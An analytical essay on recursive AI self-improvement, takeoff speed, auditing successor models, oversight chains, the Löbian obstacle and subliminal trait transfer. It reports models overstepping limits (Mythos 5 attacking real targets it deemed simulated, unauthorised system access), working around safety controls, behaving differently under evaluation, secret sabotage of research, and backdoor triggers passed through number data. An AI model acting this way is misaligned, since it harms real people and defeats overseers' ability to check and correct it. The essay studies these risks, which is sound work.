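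The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because the difference between a factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001 takes many generations to appear. If two piles each start with 1,000 neutrons, after ten generations the first has about 990 and the second about 1,010. After 10,000 generations, the first has practically none and the second has about 22 million. In Fermi's pile, 10,000 generations would take around a quarter of an hour, but a lab that trains a new model every few months needs two or three years for ten generations. If AI's feedback strength rose slightly above its threshold, nobody would notice much at first.

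A sudden takeoff would require very short generations or a jump in AI ability well past the threshold. Yudkowsky argues for a jump using two examples. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke the trend in Go performance even though it added little new technology to earlier AI. Humans and chimpanzees have very similar brains, yet humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have come nowhere near doing so. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are, so the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce very broad ability, whatever evolution was selecting for.

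So far, events fit Christiano better. AI systems that help improve AI but can't do it alone have been in regular use for more than a year. A sharp jump could still come later, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about a third. He also doesn't think a smooth takeoff is a safe one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

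Even if weak self-improvers come first, people need time to learn from them. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could make the jumps between releases larger, which would remove society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A lab might still learn from intermediate versions it never released, but outsiders would not.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone. He compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models about what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk.

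Experience with intermediate systems can also mislead people. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators and behaves well to avoid getting caught. A slightly later system can hide everything, so it misbehaves. The ability to conceal has improved gradually, but the behaviour changes suddenly, and years of experience with the earlier system would have made its operators overconfident.

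### Losing control slowly, and holding a fast takeoff

A gradual takeoff can escape control if people compare each system only with the one before. Suppose each generation misbehaves 10 per cent more often than the last, and the tests are too coarse to detect the change. Every generation passes, but after 25 generations misbehaviour is almost 11 times as common as at the start. Anthropic describes a similar danger, in which today's rare cases of misalignment compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent while people understand them less. Also comparing each new system with a fixed early one would catch this drift, provided that the tests still worked on the later systems.

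People can also gradually lose the ability to reverse a step. An AI system might take over a lab's code, then its security, then the software that hospitals and power companies run on. Each handover could be sensible and come with a year's notice. Eventually, switching the system off would do too much damage for anyone to seriously consider it, even though nobody had decided to give up that option.

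People can slow a potentially fast takeoff by requiring approval for each new generation of AI. The strength of the feedback determines how quickly AI could build a better successor, but a large training run still needs many thousands of chips, and people can refuse to supply them. Suppose an AI could produce a successor ten times as capable every week. If people approved only one generation every six months, capability would rise a hundredfold in a year instead of by a factor of 10^52. They could also wait longer between approvals, as long as no rival lab, stolen copy or rogue agent continued the process elsewhere.

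A hundredfold rise in a year would still be very hard to oversee, because each step would be as large as before. The steps might even grow, because AI could keep finding better training methods while a successor waits for approval, and the next training run could use all of them at once. To keep the steps small, a lab would have to limit both how often a new system could start work and how much more capable each one could be than the last, for instance by training it with less compute.

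## Whether people can judge a new system before it builds the next

Slowing a takeoff helps only if people can use the time to tell a safe successor from a dangerous one. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Only an audit can stop a successor before it starts work, so it has to find faults that would otherwise show up later.

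Auditors can test a model's capabilities and behavior, inspect its internals, and review the records of its training and use. Anthropic did all of this for Claude Mythos 5.1 and published the results in September 2026 in its *System Card* (2026), the report a developer releases with a new model. The card also covers Fable 5.1, which has the same weights and stronger safeguards.

### What each kind of check can show

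Ability tests score a model on set tasks, and the ability that matters most in a successor is AI research. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers and engineers, and found that the model sped up the company's research about as much as existing trends predicted. METR's outside tests were consistent with this. A high score shows that a model can do a task, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't. The model might do better in another harness or with more time, or it might have held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1.

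Tests of behaviour examine what the model does with its abilities. In Anthropic's automated audit, AI systems put the model through many invented situations and score its conduct. Overall, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was more likely than Opus 5 to believe people who said they had permission for something when it couldn't check, but less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. So there was no simple answer to whether the new model was safer than the old ones.

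Rare faults are hard to find in tests. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 responses has a 90 per cent chance of never appearing in a test of 1,000. To be 95 per cent sure that a fault is rarer than one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 responses without seeing it. At that rate, a successor that carried out a million research tasks could still produce 100 cases. Anthropic found the Mythos 5.1 cases because it was already using the model internally. A lab that wanted approval before any internal use would have to do without such evidence or get it from a closely supervised trial.

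Researchers inspect a model's internals by recording the numbers that pass through the network and looking for patterns that correspond to particular ideas. This can reveal things the model doesn't write down. In the system card for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. A behavioural test would show the same action whether the model had made an innocent mistake or knew it was breaking a rule, and the two faults need different fixes. But researchers mostly find the patterns they know to look for, so a clean inspection doesn't rule out a fault nobody has thought of.

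Records can show what happened during training and earlier tests if someone searches the right ones. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking security tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out some transcripts that should have been included. In August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and several stronger models.

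Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute would need more than 75 years of full-time work to do the same review, so the result depends on how reliably Claude recognises misconduct by other versions of Claude.

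### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. A test can saturate below 100 per cent because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. Anthropic reports that scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data, rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later.

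For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic tested how well a version of the model trained without safeguards could run an influence campaign. It scored in the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. That is a fair description of the evidence, but a review that decides whether a model can go ahead also needs a rule for inconclusive results. Such a result should hold the model back if the developer has to show that it's safe, but not if critics have to show that it's dangerous.

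New tests are slow to make. When METR measured Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it found that the model could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. Anthropic says the length of task that AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, 16 hours becomes 128 hours within a year, or more than three working weeks. Testers usually have to pay people to do the tasks to find out how long they take, so each extension of the test takes longer and costs more than the last. A takeoff would make this worse, because models would improve faster but people would still need as long to do the tasks.

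Saturation also leaves more to the developer's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next model's system card, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by impression whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions are good, but wants to know in advance what score would lead to a different one. His main disagreement is about AI research. A few days after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, the company decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed a threshold in this area. Without a score fixed beforehand, a developer might never decide that a series of moderate improvements had crossed a threshold.

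### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in 96 per cent of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and can behave the same whether or not it believes it. But if it behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, the test results could be badly misleading.

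Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real situations but only 0.1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in about 0.3 per cent of them, and the true rate will be about 17 times as high. More runs would make the testers' estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

It is unclear how much this matters for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures in the model's system card. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed transcripts of the behavioural audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected at least one of its choices. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 35 per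 cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. AISI's figure of 96 per cent doesn't conflict with the 43 per cent, because it comes from other tests and counts any consideration of whether the situation was a test.

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic doesn't estimate which way the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. That would be worth knowing, and researchers have a way to look for it. They can weaken the internal pattern linked to suspicion, run the same test again and see whether the model behaves worse.

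A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access on and some safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI's own inquiry, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Asking a model about its values is also a poor substitute for watching what it does. When the AISI researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it often said that such an attack would harm real people, but in the same situations it frequently attacked anyway.

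Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. This seems right, because the model may behave the same way when it mistakes a real situation for a test. Good behaviour deserves less credit if the model suspected a test. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in repeats of the exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training made the newer models safer or they were more aware of being tested.

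All this happened after Mythos 5 had passed its pre-release checks. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", partly because the recent incidents had made the company less certain. Evidence about one generation arrived just in time to affect the judgement of the next, and it would have come too late if the generations had been shorter.

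Monitoring a model in use can catch some of what an audit misses, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that recent models' reasoning has become harder to monitor.

### Review becomes the slowest stage

Even good evidence takes time to read. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes most of the company's code. It regards this as an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit how fast the whole can go.

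The same thing would happen to whole generations of AI systems. As AI speeds up the other work, a review of fixed length takes up a growing share of the time needed to build each generation, until a lab that wants to go faster has little left to cut except the review.

People who can't keep up can leave some of the work unread, accept less of it, or let AI do most of the reading. Anthropic's engineers, for example, have eight times as much code to merge as in 2024. If they could read twice as fast as before, they could leave three quarters of it unread or merge only a quarter of it. Anthropic has already started to have AI read code, although its automated reviewer would have missed about two thirds of the bugs behind past incidents. The company also had Claude review its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1.

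Instead of reading everything, human reviewers can check random samples, concentrate on changes to training and security, and plant known faults to find out how many the AI reviewer catches. If a team plants 200 faults in a month's work and the AI reviewer finds 190, the team learns that it misses about 5 per cent of faults like those, but learns little about faults that nobody knew how to plant.

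### A conclusion with too little evidence behind it

Outside reviewers can catch errors that a developer's own staff overlook. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion.

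The argument relied on the staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR's more basic objection was that the argument focused on full automation. The report had left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research while people still did part of the work, which could also be dangerous.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. METR had also run its own evaluations since the release of Opus 4.6, and these suggested that the model couldn't automate any important field of research. The lack of any public report that it had done so suggested the same.

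So the answer was probably right, but the written case for it was not good enough, and some of the evidence that made up for this became available only after people had started using the model. The delay matters little if a model turns out to be weak. But if a system could build its own successor, anyone deciding whether to let it start work would need that evidence beforehand, when there would be no record of use. METR's later review of the August report found it plausible that newer models had already crossed an early warning threshold, which suggests that a comfortable margin can disappear quickly.

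Such reviews also depend on what the developer allows. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. AISI did test the next model in advance. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that outsiders can't repeat some of the headline results for Mythos 5, because they came from in-house tests and set-ups that only Anthropic can use. The practice is common across the industry, and by Simula's account Anthropic is more open than OpenAI and Google about how it compares models and whether test questions leaked into the training data.

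### Letting each generation check the next

If people can't check a successor unaided, they might get help from the last system they trusted. Once they trust the successor, it could help them check the system after it, and so on. Christiano developed an early version of this idea, called iterated amplification, and published it in 2018 with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei.

Suppose a person has to decide whether a long piece of research is sound. The person splits the question into easier ones and gives these to copies of an AI assistant. One copy checks the code and another checks the statistics, and each can split its own question further. The person then combines the answers. This team is slower than a single copy but can handle harder questions. Next, the developers train a new model to produce the team's answers quickly on its own. Copies of the new model then replace the old assistant,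 which makes the team stronger, and the process repeats. At each stage, the new model is supervised by a person working with systems that people already have some reason to trust, and this team can spend far more time on a question than the new model does.

The method needs questions that people can split into parts. They can check a proof line by line, but they may not be able to split up the question of whether a research direction is promising. A small error in the assistant's answers can also become part of the next model's training. The 2018 experiments used simple algorithmic problems, so they couldn't settle how serious these difficulties would be in real research.

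In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weak model can train a stronger one. They had a model at about the level of GPT-2 label examples, with some mistakes, and trained GPT-4 on those labels. With an adjustment that let GPT-4 keep its confident answers when they disagreed with the labels, it performed close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. GPT-4 beat its teacher because it had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the labels only had to draw that out. The results were much poorer when the task was to predict which answers people would prefer, which is closer to what developers need. On that task, Claude agents later closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. The strong model had no reason to mislead its supervisor in these experiments, so they are encouraging evidence that a weaker system can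 teach a stronger one, but little evidence that it could detect deception.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied that harder case in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or see through an opponent. They gave each model a chess-style Elo rating for its play on each side and compared these ratings with one for its general ability. They then calculated how likely a chain of overseers would be to succeed against an opponent rated 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. A gap of that size means that people prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven.

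| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | judge which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | help a group find the hidden traitor among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The debate result is less good than it looks, because a judge would be right half the time by flipping a coin. The other three results are low, and all of them fall as the gap grows. These figures are already for the best number of steps.

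### The size of each step and the number of steps

Engels and colleagues assume that every check in the chain has to succeed. If one fails, an untrustworthy system oversees the next step, and nothing it approves can be relied on. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is therefore the product of the chances for each step. If three checks each work 90 per cent of the time, all three will work together 73 per cent of the time.

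For one step, they use the standard Elo formula:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is the opponent's rating in the game minus the overseer's. In the simplest version of the model, each point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating on either side. Then d equals the gap in general ability at that step, minus any advantage the game gives the overseer.

Suppose the final system is 1,200 points above the one people trust now. The table shows what happens when a lab covers that distance in different numbers of equal steps. In the third column, the overseer has an 800-point advantage in the game, so it would beat an opponent of equal ability 99 times in 100. In the last column, it has no advantage and would beat that opponent half the time.

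| Number of steps | Ability gap per step | Whole chain succeeds, 800-point advantage | Whole chain succeeds, no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 400 | 75% | 0.08% |
| 7 | 171 | 83% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 60 | 76% | less than 0.00001% |

The third column shows why small steps help. With a single step, the opponent is so far ahead that the overseer usually loses. Three steps give the overseer a good chance, and seven are best. Beyond seven, smaller steps hardly improve any single check, because the overseer already wins almost every time, but each extra check adds its own chance of failure of close to 1 per cent. With 100 steps, the chain would succeed only about a third of the time.

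Without the advantage, extra steps lower the chance of success. Even against an opponent of equal ability, the overseer loses half its games, so a long chain of steps would almost certainly fail. In this case, a single step is best in the model, but its chance of success is one in a thousand. It would be sensible to stop and find a better way of checking, such as giving the overseer more time, better tools or access to the other system's internals.

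Much depends on whether the overseer or the opponent gains more from intelligence. In Debate and Wargames, overseers got better as their general ability rose and opponents stayed about the same, which is the pattern people should hope for. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the overseers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more because they got better at writing flaws that worked. The more intelligent opponents were no better at getting a working flaw past the overseer. Code is the main thing AI now produces in the labs, so this result most needs repeating with stronger models and real software.

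The percentages shouldn't be applied to real labs. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, and a model that became deceptive in training may be quite different to deal with. The flaws in the code were often obvious to people, and talking about escape in a story is different from escaping. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the rest by assuming that the steps are independent, but successive checks could share a blind spot. Running several copies of one checker on the same successor has the same weakness. Three checkers that each miss a tenth of all faults will all miss the same fault only one time in a thousand if their errors are unrelated, but copies with the same blind spots may all miss the same tenth. A trusted system might also pass hidden traits to its successor through training data that it helped to write.

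If each new generation of AI systems has the same chance p of getting past its checks and causing a permanent loss of control, the chance that people are still in control after n generations is (1 − p)^n. Engels and colleagues define the half-life of control as the time it takes for that chance to fall to half. If p is 2 per cent, the half-life is about 34 generations, which is more than eight years if a generation takes three months and about eight months if it takes a week.

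## Whether a successor keeps the aims of the system that built it

People would need fewer checks on each generation if AI systems reliably gave their successors good aims. For that to happen, a builder has to want its successor to share its aims, be able to pass them on, and have the aims people intended. If the builder's aims have a hidden fault and it copies them perfectly, the fault survives in a system that is more capable and harder to check.

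An aim here is an outcome that a system reliably acts to bring about across many situations. An AI "wants" an outcome if it acts this way, whether or not it has feelings about it.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would try to keep its goals, because it would judge any change to itself by the goals it already has. For example, an agent that loves books would reject a change that would make it content to burn them, because that future is terrible by its present standards. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves in detail before changing anything, and to write their goals down explicitly so that later versions would keep serving them.

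He allowed three exceptions. An agent might have an odd goal that refers to itself, so that the best way to achieve the goal is to change it. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it never expects to use. And an agent might gain from adopting a desire for revenge, if showing this to rivals would stop them from attacking.

Bostrom made much the same argument but limited it to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent will drop a subgoal when it learns of a better route to its final goals. He thought that for software, keeping those goals matters even more than survival, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy. Such an agent could accept being replaced as long as the replacement had the same final goals. People are less consistent, and may decide to have a child even though they expect their values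 to change as a result.

Both arguments assume an agent with settled goals about the future, but training doesn't necessarily produce one. A language model might instead have many habits that suit different situations and don't form an overall goal that it would try to protect.

### Salib's argument that an AI would hold back

Omohundro concluded that AI systems would want to improve themselves, since more ability helps with almost any goal, and that people couldn't stop them. An AI that can't edit its own code, for instance, might build another system to do the work. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from similar premises and reaches the opposite conclusion. Salib argues that people have reason to fear an AI more capable than they are, because they don't know how to give it the right goals, and that an AI about to build a more capable successor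 has the same reason to fear that successor.

In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger system and tells it to collect steel. The new system may take apart the machines the first AI runs on. Giving the successor the same goal may not help. Training usually rewards an AI only for what it does itself, so each system might aim to make as many clips as possible with its own machines, and the two would compete for steel.

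Even if both systems were rewarded for every paper clip that either one made, the successor could learn different goals through goal misgeneralisation, in which a system comes to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training. Salib describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests with keys. Training always included more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key. When the researchers put it in a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest. The first paper-clip AI might likewise have learned to value bending metal, while its successor found a faster method and learned to value casting it. The successor would make more clips, but the first AI would not value them because they were cast.

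The first AI can't simply copy its learned goals into its successor, because they are spread over billions of weights and nobody knows how to read them out. Salib thinks an AI that retrains itself runs the same risk as one that builds a separate successor. In a shorter version for the Alignment Forum, Salib adds that the AI might not be able to reverse a bad change, because the changed system would try to keep its new goals.

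Some improvements look safer for an AI. It could make exact copies of itself, though copies with self-centred goals would be rivals too. It could also move to faster hardware, but that might require a chip factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing.

Salib argues that whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and solving the alignment problem. He expects it to recognise the danger first, since almost anyone can follow the argument, while very few people can advance the state of the art in AI. He expects alignment last, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI with the wrong goals than one with the right ones. An AI that gained the abilities in this order would reach roughly human level, see the risk and stop. Salib therefore predicts that progress would level off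 for a time at about that point, at least if the AI systems had any say, which would give people a chance to solve alignment first.

### Where the argument is weak

The argument requires an AI that cares about its own goals. Salib acknowledges this by setting aside tool-like systems that have no model of their goals and that people might use to improve AI. That exception could cover many systems, because a model that speeds up training code on request may have no preference about the next model's goals. Such indifference would remove its reason to hold back from improving AI and its reason to interfere with the successor's training.

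Foreseeing the risk is the easiest condition to meet. Even GPT-4 could explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one. But a model can state a danger and still fail to act on it. Mythos 5 said that certain attacks would harm real people and then carried them out. The AI Salib describes has to apply that reasoning to its own work, possibly during a routine task that involves only a small part of the successor.

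An AI might also find it easier to align its successor than people find it to align an AI. People want an AI to respect a complicated and partly contradictory set of human values, whereas an AI with a simple goal might be able to specify it exactly. The AI could experiment on copies of itself and start its successor from its own weights, which would probably preserve more of its aims than training from random ones. Salib's reply about goals locked inside the weights is strong for present methods, but it would be much weaker if AI research produced good tools for reading weights, a problem labs already ask AI to work on.

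An AI that meets all these conditions might still help build its successor, because refusing is only worthwhile if it prevents the successor from being built. Suppose an AI expects people to replace it within a year whatever it does. It thinks a replacement built without its help would have a 5 per cent chance of sharing its goals, and that helping could raise this to 20 per cent. Helping is then the better choice, even though the successor probably won't share its goals either way. Competition between labs makes this situation more likely, since one lab's AI can't stop another lab from going ahead.

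Salib's answer to the problem of competition is that AI systems might cooperate better than people do, by showing each other their code or by reasoning that exact copies will make the same choice. He adds that they might also hold back human research by corrupting data, planting bugs and steering teams into dead ends, and suggests this might save people from building superintelligence. But an AI that secretly sabotages research is already a failure of control, even if its reasons happen to suit people.

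Developers can also train away a model's reluctance to work on its successor. A model that declines this work does badly at tasks its developer cares about, so the developer will probably retrain or replace it. Over several rounds, this favours models that don't mind what their successors are like, or that hide their objections.

So far, AI systems have shown little of the restraint Salib predicted. They already do much of the engineering work on their successors, and progress at Anthropic has apparently sped up. An AI that held back for Salib's reasons would look like it was sandbagging, and Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging in Mythos 5.1. Salib could fairly answer that these systems can't yet build a successor alone and may not have goals worth protecting. His argument is a good reason to doubt that every capable AI will rush to improve itself, but people can't rely on such restraint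 to slow the takeoff.

Anthropic mentions a more attractive form of restraint, where models that can't solve alignment are wise enough to halt development. They would stop out of concern for people rather than to protect their own goals. Their restraint would help only if they already had the aims people intended.

### Why proof can't simply be passed down

Suppose a builder does want its successor to share its aims. Ideally, the builder could prove that the successor will share them, and the successor could prove the same about the next system. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in a paper they announced as *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

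In the simplest version, a parent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. T has axioms and rules for basic arithmetic and for reasoning about programs. The parent is considering a child that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It can't list everything the child will do, because a child whose every move the parent could predict would be no cleverer than the parent. So it needs a general argument:

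1. The child will take an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the child takes will be safe.

The parent can establish the first line by reading the child's code, but it can't establish the second. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true" only when T can already prove the statement itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

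The proof of Löb's theorem starts with any statement S, such as "this action is safe", and assumes that the formal system T can prove that if S is provable in T, then S is true.

1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then S is true".
2. Suppose that T proves L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T can also prove that it has proved L. Putting this together with what L states, T proves S.
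3. T can go through step 2 itself. Since T trusts its proofs of S, it concludes that if T proves L, then S is true.
4. That conclusion is L, so T has now proved L.
5. T can check that proof too, and from L it follows that S is true.

T has proved S without examining the action. The same steps work for any statement, including "0 = 1", so a system that trusted all its own proofs would prove every false statement. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. The parent can approve a particular action after seeing the proof, but it can't approve in advance whatever the child will later prove.

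Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent that rewrites its own code has the same difficulty as one that delegates to another agent. It can't even affirm that its reasoning was sound before the change.

### Ways round the obstacle

A parent can trust a child that uses a weaker proof system. If the parent has T plus an axiom stating that T's proofs are reliable, it can approve a child that uses T alone. But each generation has one fewer of these axioms than its parent, so a line that starts with 20 can approve at most 20 generations. This is a poor way to build better successors, because later generations can also prove less about the world.

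Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid this decline. In one, the systems form an endless chain, and each trusts the next as long as some number doesn't encode a contradiction in a stronger theory. The parent can verify this for any given number but can't prove it for all numbers at once, which prevents the paradox. As a side effect, the agents believe that a standard foundation of mathematics is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician thinks. In the other construction, trust depends on an unknown number k. If the child proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent concludes that it is safe for k − 1. Someone outside the system can make k as large as they like, but it's hard to say what the number would mean to the agent. The constructions show that trust between agents of equal strength is logically possible, but neither was meant as a design for a real AI.

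Other researchers change the logic. Weaver replaces "T can prove this" with the weaker notion that the agent is entitled to assert it, and the resulting systems in effect verify their own soundness. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself in this way. It offers two replacements that remain consistent.

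An agent can also reason with probabilities instead of certainties, and Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to such agents. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Abram Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport sketch some first results for them. They consider an agent that chooses a complete policy, which specifies what to do in every situation, by comparing how well each policy is likely to turn out. They assume the world rewards agents only for their behaviour, not for how they think. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it. The two are equally good, so the agent never has a positive reason to modify itself.

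That result still allows an agent to change its goals if it is indifferent between keeping them and changing them. Demski and colleagues call the result "not very satisfying" because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision it can't foresee. For an agent that decides one situation at a time, they had to assume that its separate decisions never work against each other. They think such theorems need much more development before people can draw much practical advice from them.

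### What the obstacle means for neural networks

Labs rely on tests rather than proofs, and an AI that built a successor would probably do the same. A builder that is 99 per cent confident in its successor's aims doesn't claim the certainty that Löb's theorem rules out, so the theorem doesn't prevent neural networks from building successors they have good reason to trust. It also doesn't prevent anyone from proving particular facts about a successor's software, such as that a program can't reach the internet. A proof about aims would be much harder, because someone would first have to define an aim in terms of billions of weights.

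Because of this obstacle, people cannot count on a first system to prove itself trustworthy once and pass that guarantee down a line of successors without weakening it. The known ways around the obstacle are too artificial for real use or give only probabilities. If every handover leaves some chance of error, the overall risk grows with the number of handovers.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

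An AI system could also pass on to its successor aims that nobody intended, and more intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct them. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems will probably change themselves when they can, but not necessarily in ways people would like, because they may want to keep traits that people consider faults. Some people become kinder as they learn more, but a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined may kill more effectively.

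An AI system may pass some traits to its successor without aiming to. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on those numbers. The data never mentioned owls, but the student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a student that replied "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" after being trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher.

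The owl preference passed between models that shared a base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a model in the Chinese Qwen family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer in both directions between Qwen and OLMo, an open American model, using preferences for cats, dogs and tigers. In four of the six cases, students named the animal less often than an untrained model did. The largest rise was from 11.9 to 13.2 per cent, so the paper concludes that no transfer took place.

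The same paper offers an explanation. Researchers can often give a model a trait by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the numbers passing through its network. A teacher with the trait has a similar pattern inside it, which slightly affects everything it writes. When a student with the same starting weights learns to imitate the teacher's output, training pushes it towards the same pattern. The same training changes a model with different starting weights in some other way. In support of this, traits that a steering vector couldn't produce didn't pass to students.

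A preference for owls is very different from a harmful aim. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated traits, always using a teacher and student from the same base model. They trained one teacher to count the letters in lists of words, and it reached 95.2 per cent accuracy. They then trained a student only on this teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, with anything about letters or spelling removed. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. In a simpler version of the experiment, answers from an untrained teacher produced no improvement.

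Another experiment tested a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student was trained only on numbers, yet it answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and none of those with men's names. It answered in French nearly as often for women's names that weren't in the teacher's training data. This is worrying because an auditor who didn't know the trigger could easily miss the behaviour.

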